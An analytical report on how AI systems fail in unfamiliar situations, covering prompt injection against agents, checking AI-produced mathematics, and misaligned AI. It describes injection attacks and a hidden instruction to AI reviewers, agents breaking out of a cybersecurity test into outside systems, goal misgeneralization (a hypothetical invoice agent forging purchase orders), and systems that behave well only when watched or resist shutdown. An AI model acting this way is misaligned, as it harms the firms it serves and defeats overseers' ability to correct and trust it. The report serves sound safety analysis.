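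In December 2025 both organizations said publicly that the problem may be permanent. David C wrote that there was a good chance nobody would ever properly mitigate prompt injection, and OpenAI wrote that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that outside experts called the risks "a feature not a bug". OpenAI's admission carries particular weight because the company sells the product. But even if prompt injection is never fully solved, its success rate could still be very low.

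OpenAI's post doesn't include a success rate for attacks before or after the update it announces, so readers can't tell how much the update helped. Even a published rate could understate the risk from repeated attempts. If one attempt works 1% of the time, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. A rate measured with a fixed list of old attacks is even less useful for predicting the success of new ones, as the Go programs' good results against old attackers show.

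OpenAI's main defence is also an arms race, in which its automated attacker finds a weakness and the agent trains against it. The Go results are a reason to doubt that this defence will ever be complete. OpenAI may still find many attacks before outsiders do, because its attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't, and the company has far more computing power than most criminals. But it has more kinds of input to defend against than a Go program does, since an agent on the open web can encounter any text, not just board positions.

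### What still works against an opponent

An adversary weakens each of the usual remedies for AI's failures in unfamiliar situations. Better training, for example, removes the failures that developers know about, but an adversary looks for the ones that remain.

Restricting an agent to familiar conditions works when unfamiliar cases arise without deceit, because honest suppliers don't disguise their invoices. But if the agent pays only known suppliers, a thief will pretend to be one. The restriction is harder to evade if the agent checks for a purchase order in the firm's own records, since a thief can't easily add one there, than if it checks only the look of the invoice, which a thief can copy. An adversary can also deliberately push a system outside its familiar conditions. For example, if a driverless car halts whenever something blocks its lane, a person can stop it by putting a traffic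 cone in front of it.

Detectors have a similar weakness. Suppose a detector catches 95% of suspicious invoices, and a thief's attempts to get past it are independent. A thief who tries 59 versions of an invoice has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. An opponent can also exploit a system that asks for help, since 1,000 deliberately strange invoices would cost the firm $20,000 in checks at $20 each. Goldwasser and colleagues developed a method that works even when an opponent chooses the cases, but it gives no useful guarantee for a large neural network.

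*AutoDojo* (2026), a test that generates new attacks against whatever defence an agent uses, makes the same point about detectors of malicious text. A developer can train a detector on the attacks that beat it, but *AutoDojo* will then search for attacks that beat the new version. The strongest defences it tested, CaMeL and ROPE, restrict where the details of an action may come from instead of trying to recognize malicious text. An invoice agent built this way might take account numbers only from the firm's list of suppliers, so even an email that fooled the agent couldn't make it pay an account that isn't on the list.

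Limits on permissions also still work, because they don't depend on the agent recognizing the attack. David C recommends safeguards outside the language model, and endorses the rule that an agent reading a stranger's message should have no more privileges than the stranger. But the firm has to calculate its limits differently. When unfamiliar invoices arrived at random, a cap of $1,000 per payment kept expected harm below 20 cents per invoice. A thief with a reliable trick can collect the full $1,000 every time, so the daily limit matters more than the average harm per invoice. A limit on payments also doesn't stop an agent from sending a stranger the firm's customer list.

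Monitoring can help by limiting how many attempts an attacker gets. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine an attack, so a run of failed attempts may reveal them. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a sender whom the firm blocks after 20 attempts has a 2% chance of success. This works only if the attacker has to practise on the firm's own system.

These safeguards reduce what the agent does alone. OpenAI advises users to keep Atlas logged out of their accounts where possible, give it narrow tasks and check its requests for confirmation. David C goes further, writing that a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. This limits some kinds of work based on what an attacker could do with the agent's access, rather than on how often the agent makes mistakes.

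### People fall for tricks too

OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams that target people. Firms still let clerks pay invoices even though some fall for fraud. They require a second signature for large payments, call suppliers to confirm new bank details and accept some losses. If an agent with the same controls loses less to fraud than a clerk does, the firm has little reason to prefer the clerk.

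Comparing an AI agent with a human clerk is fair for a single attempt, but less so for a repeated attack. Suppose 1,000 firms each employ a clerk, and a fraudulent email fools 5% of clerks. A thief who sends it to everyone robs about 50 firms, and some of the other 950 clerks may report it. If the firms all use the same agent, the thief can buy access to a copy, practise in private until an email works, and then send that email to all 1,000. Nobody else sees the failed attempts, and at a cent each, 10,000 of them cost $100.

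Keeping the model secret doesn't fully prevent this. The program that Wang and colleagues trained only against KataGo also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. Those rates are low, but a thief with 1,000 targets needs only a few successes. Firms can make the trick harder to reuse by giving their agents different tools, limits and records to check against, since a thief can't practise on those.

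One update can still protect every copy, so the losses depend on how quickly the agent's supplier acts. If the supplier takes three days to notice and fix the problem, and each firm caps its agent's payments at $5,000 a day, no firm loses more than $15,000, but the thief could take up to $15 million in all.

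## Whether research is unfamiliar work by nature

A thief who attacks an invoice agent can fail thousands of times and still profit, because he loses almost nothing on each failure and one success is enough. Research can also tolerate many failures. A mathematician who tries 50 approaches to a problem needs only one to work, as long as she can tell which one did.

But research also looks like the worst job to give a system that does badly in unfamiliar situations:

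1. A discovery is something nobody knew before.
2. What nobody knew can't be in a system's training data.
3. AI systems do worse on cases unlike their training data.
4. So people shouldn't trust them to do research.

Anyone who accepts what Marcus or Landgrebe and Smith say about novelty has some reason to accept this argument too. If it is right, it rules out delegating some of the most valuable work people hope to give AI, such as finding new medicines.

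### What has to be new in a discovery

The second premise is true of the discovery but not of the steps that lead to it. Probably nobody has ever multiplied 48,210,377 by 90,663,151, so the answer is new, but a child could find it with long multiplication. A proof can also be new as a whole even though every line follows from the one before by a rule that thousands of earlier proofs have used.

At least four things can be new in a piece of research, and they are not equally easy to check.

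| What is new | Example | How people can check the work |
|---|---|---|
| The question | A conjecture nobody had thought of | Search the literature, then ask experts whether it is worth answering |
| The method | A branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem | See whether it produces a result that holds up |
| The result | A proof of a conjecture that has been open for decades | Go through the proof line by line |
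| The standard of judgement | Accepting a proof that no person can follow | Argue about it until the field agrees |

Only the result of the multiplication is new. An AI system that solves a famous old problem also produces a new result, but people had already chosen the question and agreed on what would count as an answer.

Sometimes the method is new as well. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to that problem before. Related techniques solved other important problems within days. The branch already existed, so a sceptic could call this a recombination of familiar parts. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks models have moved beyond recombination, but The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* leaves open whether scientific progress is ever more than clever recombination with some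 reasoning added. This question hardly matters for deciding what to delegate, because if recombining familiar parts is enough to solve open problems, a system can make discoveries without being good at novelty in any deeper sense.

People can also mistake an old result for a new one. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. As The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains, the model had done a useful literature search, finding existing papers that Bloom had missed.

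### How checking makes up for unreliable work

An AI system can get a long proof wrong even when every step is familiar, because small chances of error add up and the system also has to choose which steps to take. An unreliable system becomes useful when there is a good way to check its answers.

If a system makes 1,000 attempts and is right in 5% of them, 50 are right and 950 are wrong. In the table, the checker is assumed to accept every right answer, and the rate at which it accepts wrong ones varies.

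| Share of wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 190 | 21% |
| 1% | About 10 | 84% |
| 0.01% | About 0.1 | 99.8% |

The system is equally unreliable in every row. The answers accepted by the worst checker are usually wrong, and those accepted by the best are almost never wrong.

Repeated attempts help in research, but a model that lacks the right idea may fail the same way every time.

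So the discovery argument needs another premise, that nobody can catch the errors before they matter. Mathematics is where that premise is weakest.

### Open problems with a strict checker

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its core program accepts or rejects each proof, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote it.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used Lean to test AI on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. He included only problems whose solution, if a person had produced it, would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

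Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents the test as a more rigorous way to use Erdős problems, which were already an informal measure of progress. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. To succeed, it must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, and a separate program checks that it proved the exact statement it was given, not an easier one.

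GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%) in the fixed-budget run, and reportedly five counting Epoch AI's less systematic attempts. Epoch's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 that anyone had solved by 29 October, many of them in a large release from OpenAI that month. The models Epoch had tested can't have memorized these solutions, because their training data ended before anyone had solved any of the problems.

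Astra failed on 97% of the problems in the test. An invoice agent with that record would be useless, but Astra's failures cost at most $300 each. The whole run cost no more than $20,400, or $10,200 per solved problem, and nobody had to read the 66 failed attempts to find the two that worked.

The test is also evidence for the discovery argument, which predicts failure on problems like these, because Astra usually failed. The result doesn't show why it failed, since people had also failed to solve these problems. It does show that results can be trusted even when the success rate is low, if the checker is this strict.

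### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts about 372 mathematical problems, nearly all the work of a model it had not released. The manuscripts cover most broad areas of mathematics, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and claimed some success on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. OpenAI says the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. If that share applies to the 372 problems, about 156 had one and 216 did not.

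A sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three of its 722 manuscripts the day after it released them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error was in one manuscript, but it invalidated a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, some of them to repair proofs.

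Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI credited its own internal audit with finding the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. This matters because a company that finds its own errors quickly is easier to trust than one that waits for outsiders to find them.

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but this is a poor estimate of the error rate because hardly anyone could have read many of the manuscripts carefully in a day. According to Infobae, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results without Lean proofs. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems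 that the model failed to solve. That list would help show whether the model fails on particular kinds of problem, which can't be determined from its successes alone.

Some of the questions may also be new. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI didn't respond when *Scientific American* asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model can generate questions as well as answers, though Lean can't check whether the questions are worth asking.

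### What a proof checker leaves out

Lean checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody still has to confirm that the statement means the same as the original problem. When OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August, SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that mathematicians still had to check this match for each result and judge whether the result mattered. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed the match for its results either. In Epoch's test, by contrast, people had settled the statements before any model saw them.

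Even a sound formal proof can mislead readers about the paper it comes with. In September, OpenAI released a written solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids, along with a formal proof in Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the two proofs didn't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean proof is evidence that the problem has a solution, but not that the argument in the paper is right.

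Mathematicians also want to understand why a result is true. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read one of the October papers, about a favourite problem of his, and found it so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, but Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the papers he looked at cited other researchers better than that label suggests.

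Research can require a new standard of judgement. Mathematicians have traditionally accepted a proof when enough experts have read it and agree. If software such as Lean verifies a proof that no expert can follow, mathematicians have to decide whether that is enough. They can't settle this by running Lean or by looking to past practice.

Another AI model can read the papers, but its verdict is only a reason for an expert to look more closely. When the mathematician in Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results, it called the result "a serious hallucination", which may or may not have been right. Authors can also manipulate AI reviewers. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that somebody had hidden an instruction to AI reviewers in a figure, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph. The publisher retracted the paper, but the case shows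 that using an AI reviewer brings back the problem of prompt injection.

### Research without a proof checker

Most research has no equivalent of Lean, which checks mathematical proofs automatically. In machine learning, a computer can check whether code runs, but not whether the experiment answered the question or whether the conclusion follows from the results.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues describe two case studies. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't have seen the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original work rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

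Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and people who have already answered a question may judge someone else's answer harshly. The models are also older than Astra. But the split between engineering and results is what we would expect if checking were the obstacle. An agent can see that its code needs fixing when the program crashes, but it gets no such signal when it draws a weak conclusion from a working experiment.

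The trouble can start earlier, with the choice of what to study. In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues found that specialists in language processing rated a model's research ideas as more novel than those of human experts. For their 2025 study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, they recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some from people and some from the model. Each spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper. Reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

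Scores for the model's ideas fell much more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's earlier advantage disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. An idea can therefore sound original to an expert and still prove weak. A reviewer who only reads proposals is the kind of checker in the earlier table that accepts too many wrong answers. Trying ideas out is a much better check, but doing so took the researchers more than 4,300 hours in total.

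The ideas came from a 2024 model, so newer systems may do better. Checking ideas may also take people less work if agents can do the engineering, as they did for Kirgis and colleagues. A laboratory could have agents test 1,000 ideas and have people review only the promising results, though someone would still have to notice when an agent had tested the wrong thing.

Biology offers a stricter test, because a test-tube experiment can show whether an enzyme works. But experiments can't settle who deserves credit for a discovery. Reuters reported that Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to *The New York Times*, a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

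Both accounts could be true, since "helped" can mean a lot or a little. If the Copenhagen researchers supplied the main findings, the discovery is weak evidence of how AI copes with novelty, because the model already had the most important information. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge made a similar complaint about the Navier–Stokes solution, alleging that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. Anyone who cites such a result as evidence that AI can do research alone needs to know what people contributed, though someone who only wants to use the enzyme or theorem may not care.

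### How much of the work AI does alone

OpenAI announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities.

According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours still needed human intervention. A success rate that includes tasks with human help overstates what an agent can do by itself. As a hypothetical example, if 80% of four-to-eight-hour tasks succeeded and people intervened in 55% of those successes, the agents would have succeeded without help on 36% of all the tasks.

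The interventions' implications for trust are harder to judge, because they depend on what people contributed. A researcher who approves a request for more computing time has done much less than one who notices that an experiment is testing the wrong thing. Companies could soon remove the interventions if most are trivial. But if people mostly supply judgement, the agents resemble those in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which could build an experiment but not produce a result that experts accepted.

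### When a wrong result does harm

An invoice agent does harm as soon as it pays the wrong person. A wrong theorem in an online collection does almost none until someone uses it. In research, the formula for expected harm therefore becomes something like

expected harm = chance that a wrong result passes the checks × loss if people rely on it

Suppose a firm asks an agent for 1,000 materials that might make a better battery, and 20 of them work. If each test costs $50, the 980 failures cost $49,000, which is cheap for 20 new materials. If the firm instead built a $100 million factory around one untested candidate chosen at random, it would have a 98% chance of wasting the money. The agent and the unfamiliarity of its work are the same in both cases, but testing makes its failures much less expensive.

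OpenAI's sign error shows that a mistake does more harm as more work relies on it. The error invalidated two other manuscripts within a day of publication, and could have invalidated many more if nobody had noticed it for ten years. An error in a cryptography result could do worse damage if companies had already changed how they protect data. Checks should therefore be required before anyone builds on a result.

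Some research can do harm before anyone relies on its results. An agent that controls a chemistry laboratory can start a fire whether or not its hypothesis is true, and a badly designed drug trial can injure volunteers. Such work needs the same limits on tools and permissions as any other job an agent does alone. Proving theorems on a computer with no internet access carries far less risk.

Even if each error does little harm, checking many results for errors can take a long time. If an expert needs 20 hours to check one unverified result, checking the roughly 216 problems without Lean proofs would take about 4,320 hours, more than two years of full-time work. The 20 hours is a guess, and a difficult paper could take months. OpenAI estimates that producing the results took the equivalent of about 650 hours of ChatGPT Pro. As thezvi argues, checking work is not always easier than producing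 it.

The limit on what AI can be trusted to do in research may depend on how fast people can verify results rather than on how unfamiliar the questions are. In mathematics that limit may rise quickly. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November that AI's ability to turn written proofs into formal ones was changing the field. The limit will probably rise more slowly where the only test is an expensive experiment or an expert's opinion. Even in mathematics, people still rely on opinion to decide which results matter. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that Epoch ranked the problems in another of its tests by asking mathematicians how significant they were.

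OpenAI has already had to wait for such a check. On 26 October it announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee says it wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it.

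## Whether failure under novelty makes misaligned AI less or more dangerous

An AI system's aims matter more when it acts in the world than when it writes a proof, which physicists can check without knowing those aims. Researchers call a system misaligned if it pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and such a system can do harm without making any mistakes. Failure in unfamiliar situations could make it less dangerous if its harmful plans fail, or more dangerous if it stops observing the limits it was trained to respect.

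### Why a brittle system might do less harm

A misaligned system that tried to cause large-scale harm would be doing something it had never practised. If the plan took 20 unfamiliar steps and the system had an 80% chance of getting each one right, the whole plan would have about a 1% chance of working. People might also notice failed attempts, such as a clumsy forgery or a crashed program on somebody else's server, and shut the system down while the damage was small.

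The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein makes a related argument, which *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* summarizes:

effective capability ≈ total capability × share of it applied coherently

A very capable system that keeps undermining its own efforts might therefore achieve less than a weaker system that sticks to one aim. Sohl-Dickstein thinks harm from AI is more likely to resemble industrial accidents or misinformation than a takeover by a single misaligned system.

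How reassuring this is depends on whether people notice the failures. Suppose a system keeps trying until it succeeds or someone notices a failed attempt and shuts it down. Its chance of succeeding first is

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *d*)

where *s* is the chance that an attempt works and *d* is the chance that people notice a failed one. If *s* is 1% and people notice half the failures, the system has about a 2% chance of succeeding before they stop it. If they notice only one failure in 100, its chance is about 50%.

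A harmful plan may also contain fewer unfamiliar steps than it seems to. Just as a new proof can be built from familiar steps, a new plan can consist of writing code, sending emails and moving money, which agents do every day. Brittleness therefore protects less against hacking than against plans that need skills AI has rarely practised, such as running a secret laboratory.

### When the skill survives but the goal does not

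The CoinRun agent described earlier comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). It was rewarded only for reaching the coin, and Plaut reports that such an agent collects it about 95% of the time by the end of training. When the researchers moved the coin away from the right-hand end of the level, the agent ran past it but still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, so it had kept its skills.

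Running to the end and fetching the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, so the agent could learn either goal. Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit, in new conditions, of a goal other than the one training was meant to instil. To distinguish it from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path through a level, that it is pursuing some reward or that it is following a fixed rule with no aim. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization if the agent earns little reward and, on average,

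P(path | pursuing a reward) > P(path | following a fixed rule)

In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin. But in a maze where the prize was always near the top right corner, the agent kept heading for the corner until the researchers varied the prize's position over quite a large area. *CoinRun* (2023) reports another remedy, in which an agent learned the right goal by continuing to train, without reward, on levels with the coin in new places.

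Both remedies require developers to know what to vary. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) points out that many features of the world stay fixed during training, such as the absence of a pandemic or a major war, and a system's goal may depend on any of them. The paper also shows that the problem isn't limited to one kind of game or training.

| Task | What the designers wanted | What changed | What the system did |
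|---|---|---|---|
| Game with monsters | Collect apples, and pick up shields while monsters are around | Games lasted 200 steps instead of 25, long enough to destroy the monsters | Kept collecting shields at the expense of apples |
| Forest | Cut trees slowly enough for them to grow back | The system became good at cutting trees | Cut down nearly all of them before it learned restraint |
| Arithmetic | Ask the user for unknown values, then give the answer | The sum had no unknown values | Asked what 6 was |
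| Coloured spheres | Visit the spheres in the right order, with an expert to copy | The guide visited them in the wrong order | Followed the guide despite repeated penalties |

The task with the spheres shows why skilfully following the wrong guide can be worse than incompetence. When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and achieved nothing. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1, but the agent that followed the wrong guide lost many points.

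An invoice agent could fail in the same way. If every invoice in its training was genuine, paying what the firm owes and clearing the queue would have earned the same reward. An agent that had learned to clear the queue might create a purchase order for a bill that lacks one. This takes more skill than an ordinary mistake and removes the evidence of a problem that a clerk would look for.

Shah and colleagues imagine a more extreme case, where a programming system has learned to get people to approve its code rather than to write good code. Once it is skilled enough, it hacks into banks and bribes people to click the approval button. They call this story quite implausible as written, but know of no technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe. They also admit they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples show that goal misgeneralization can happen but give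 little evidence of how often it will.

### Does capability or alignment generalize further?

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares expects AI's capabilities to generalize further than its alignment. He argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because those lessons work almost everywhere, but that nothing comparable pulls a system's goals towards what people want. A system that becomes much more capable would also have a reason to resist being shut down, whatever its goal, and this would work against any training to accept shutdown.

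His main analogy is evolution, which selected people's ancestors for having descendants. People still have the hunger and sexual desire that helped their ancestors reproduce, but once they could reason about reproduction, they invented condoms. Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training but its alignment doesn't.

Evolution is only one example, and it couldn't inspect its results and correct them as developers can. Soares accepts that developers have this advantage but doubts that current proposals make good enough use of it. He also concedes that sceptics of his view are liable to stay sceptical until it is too late. An AI's good answers to moral questions, for instance, wouldn't change his mind.

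Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, argues that alignment probably generalizes further than capability. People often write about what they value, so a model can learn human values from ordinary text. Judging an outcome is also usually easier than bringing it about. A model might recognize that emptying a pension fund is wrong long before it could do it.

Millidge's argument is more convincing about what a system knows than about what it does. In another of Shah and colleagues' hypothetical cases, an AI assistant that learned to book restaurants before the pandemic knows that Alice now prefers video calls, but still tries to talk her into a restaurant. *Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well* likewise denies that confusion about what supervisors want is the main obstacle. It argues that training favours simple solutions, which helps "acting smart" generalize more than it helps acting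 in line with human values.

If Millidge is right, developers might be able to instil good values through what a model reads. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test of this idea, in which a model was trained on documents chosen to make it either aligned or misaligned. The choice of documents affected the model's behaviour in tests close to that training, but the difference disappeared in more realistic tests of chat and agent work. This is an early result from one model, and OpenAI hopes other versions of the method will work better. The result counts against a simple remedy but doesn't settle the dispute, because the effect of the misaligned documents faded as well as that of the aligned ones.

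The answer may also depend on how closely people supervise the system. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, attributes the disagreement partly to different assumptions about supervision and reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion. Plaut points out that moving from supervised to unsupervised work is itself a distribution shift. A system that behaves well only because people are watching would pass every supervised test and fail when first left alone. He also accepts that a misaligned agent would probably hide its uncertainty and avoid asking for help, so willingness to ask can't be the safeguard against misalignment.

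### Accidents or the wrong goal?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They ran each model many times on the same task and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between runs. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, which is bias² plus variance. Systems A and B from the start of this report both succeed 90% of the time, but their incoherence would be very different. System A always fails the same tasks, so all of its error is bias and its incoherence is 0. System B fails at random, so its average result on each task is 0.1 short of success and its bias² is 0.01. Its variance is 0.09, which makes its incoherence 0.09 /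 0.1, or 90%.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every run, but the researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable.

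Their clearest finding is that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was true of every task and model they measured. They also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, because longer tasks tend to be harder. The longer attempts were considerably less consistent, though about as accurate.

The effect of making models larger or more capable was mixed:

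| Experiment | Effect on incoherence |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 models on easy general knowledge questions | Fell |
| Qwen3 models on the hardest questions | Stayed level or rose, with a lot of noise |
| Small transformers that learned to imitate a program searching for the lowest point of a curve | Rose |
| Survey in which 11 people ranked 60 AI models, organisms, people and institutions | Rose with perceived intelligence |

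In the transformer experiment, the larger models reduced their bias faster than their variance, which suggests they learned the goal before they learned to pursue it reliably. All the models were tiny, with at most 5 million parameters.

Averaging many answers reduced variance without changing bias, so errors became more coherent. Letting models reason for longer also helped slightly in most cases. But averaging is of little use when an agent can't undo its first action.

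Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still consider wrong goals a danger. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model will pursue it more consistently, and this bias could become the main source of error as other errors shrink.

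### What the measure can miss

RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that incoherence in this sense doesn't measure how often a model fails. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would hardly ever go wrong, even though nearly all of its error would be incoherent, and it could still pursue a harmful goal very effectively.

The arithmetic supports him. If a model passes a single test with probability *p*, its bias² is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so its incoherence is *p*. A model that improves from passing 10% of the time to 90% becomes nine times as incoherent by this measure, even though it fails much less often.

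RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. In their replies, the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their claims about alignment went too far, and they revised their blog post. They defended the mixed finding on size, and said that errors without a consistent goal would still be safer than errors with one. The finding on length is stronger, but it could also arise because some questions may allow long, plausible arguments for several answers and short ones for only a few, whichever model is answering.

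For misaligned AI, the most important objection is that the paper "basically assumes away" systems that deceive their supervisors. The researchers replied that such a system would show up as bias, because it would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted. But a test would reveal that bias only if it included situations in which the system would act on its goal. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal, running to the wall, but in the training levels this usually got it the coin. Its few failures there came from dying or getting stuck, and might well have looked like accidents.

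*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that incoherence has several causes that need different remedies. An agent may lose track of a safety instruction during a long task, fail to look for information that would have revealed a danger, or understand the situation and still make the wrong choice. As a test, the post proposes repeating the instruction just before the risky step and, separately, prompting the agent to investigate first. If neither changes the agent's behaviour, the problem is more likely to be its values. The post predicts that forgotten instructions explain most of the incoherence on long tasks, but does not test this. If that is right, an agent trained to show restraint could show less of it as a long task goes on, even though its goal hasn't changed.

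### Why accidents can still be catastrophic

A nuclear meltdown can kill people whether a wrong goal or a distraction caused it. If distraction gave each of 1,000 plants an independent one-in-1,000 chance of a meltdown every year, about one plant would melt down per year. But copies of an AI system with the same wrong goal may all act on it when the same opportunity arises.

Repeating an agent's work can catch random mistakes, but it is poor protection against a wrong goal. Suppose an agent makes a random mistake on 10% of runs. If it decides the same case three times independently and the firm follows the majority, the error rate falls to 2.8%. But if the agent has learned to clear the queue whatever the consequences, all three runs may choose to pay a bill the firm doesn't owe.

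In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face's systems, in incidents that are hard to describe as mere accidents. August reports from METR and OpenAI indicate that the agents' skills carried over to a setting nobody had planned for, but their respect for the test's limits did not. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked, which looks more like pursuing a goal than random error. That goal may have come from badly designed rewards, however, rather than from misgeneralization.

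### How skill and alignment combine

An unfamiliar situation can affect a system's skill, its alignment or both. Each combination carries a different risk:

| | Alignment holds | Alignment fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Skill holds** | The system does what people intended. The remaining risk comes from bad instructions or misuse. | The system competently pursues the wrong goal and may hide it. This carries the greatest risk. |
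| **Skill fails** | The system causes accidents, which can be catastrophic if it controls something dangerous. It may still ask for help. | The system's harmful attempts often fail and may expose it, but some could succeed if nobody notices the failures. |

These are matters of degree, and a system can lose some skills while keeping others. An agent might be too confused to reconcile a firm's accounts but still able to delete them. Limits on tools and permissions reduce the possible harm in all four cases, provided that the agent can't bypass them. Asking for help is most useful when a system's skill fails but its alignment holds.

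Better skills therefore have opposite effects on aligned and misaligned systems. An aligned invoice agent that gets better at handling unfamiliar bills makes fewer costly mistakes, while a misaligned agent that has learned to clear the queue gets better at forging purchase orders. A firm that counts only failed payments might see the same improvement in both, because a forged order makes a bad payment look valid.

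To tell them apart, the firm could give the agent simulated invoices it can clear only by breaking a rule, and count how often it stops. OpenAI's test of difficult or impossible tasks is similar. The firm should make the simulation look like ordinary unsupervised work, since an agent might follow the rules only when it can tell someone is checking.
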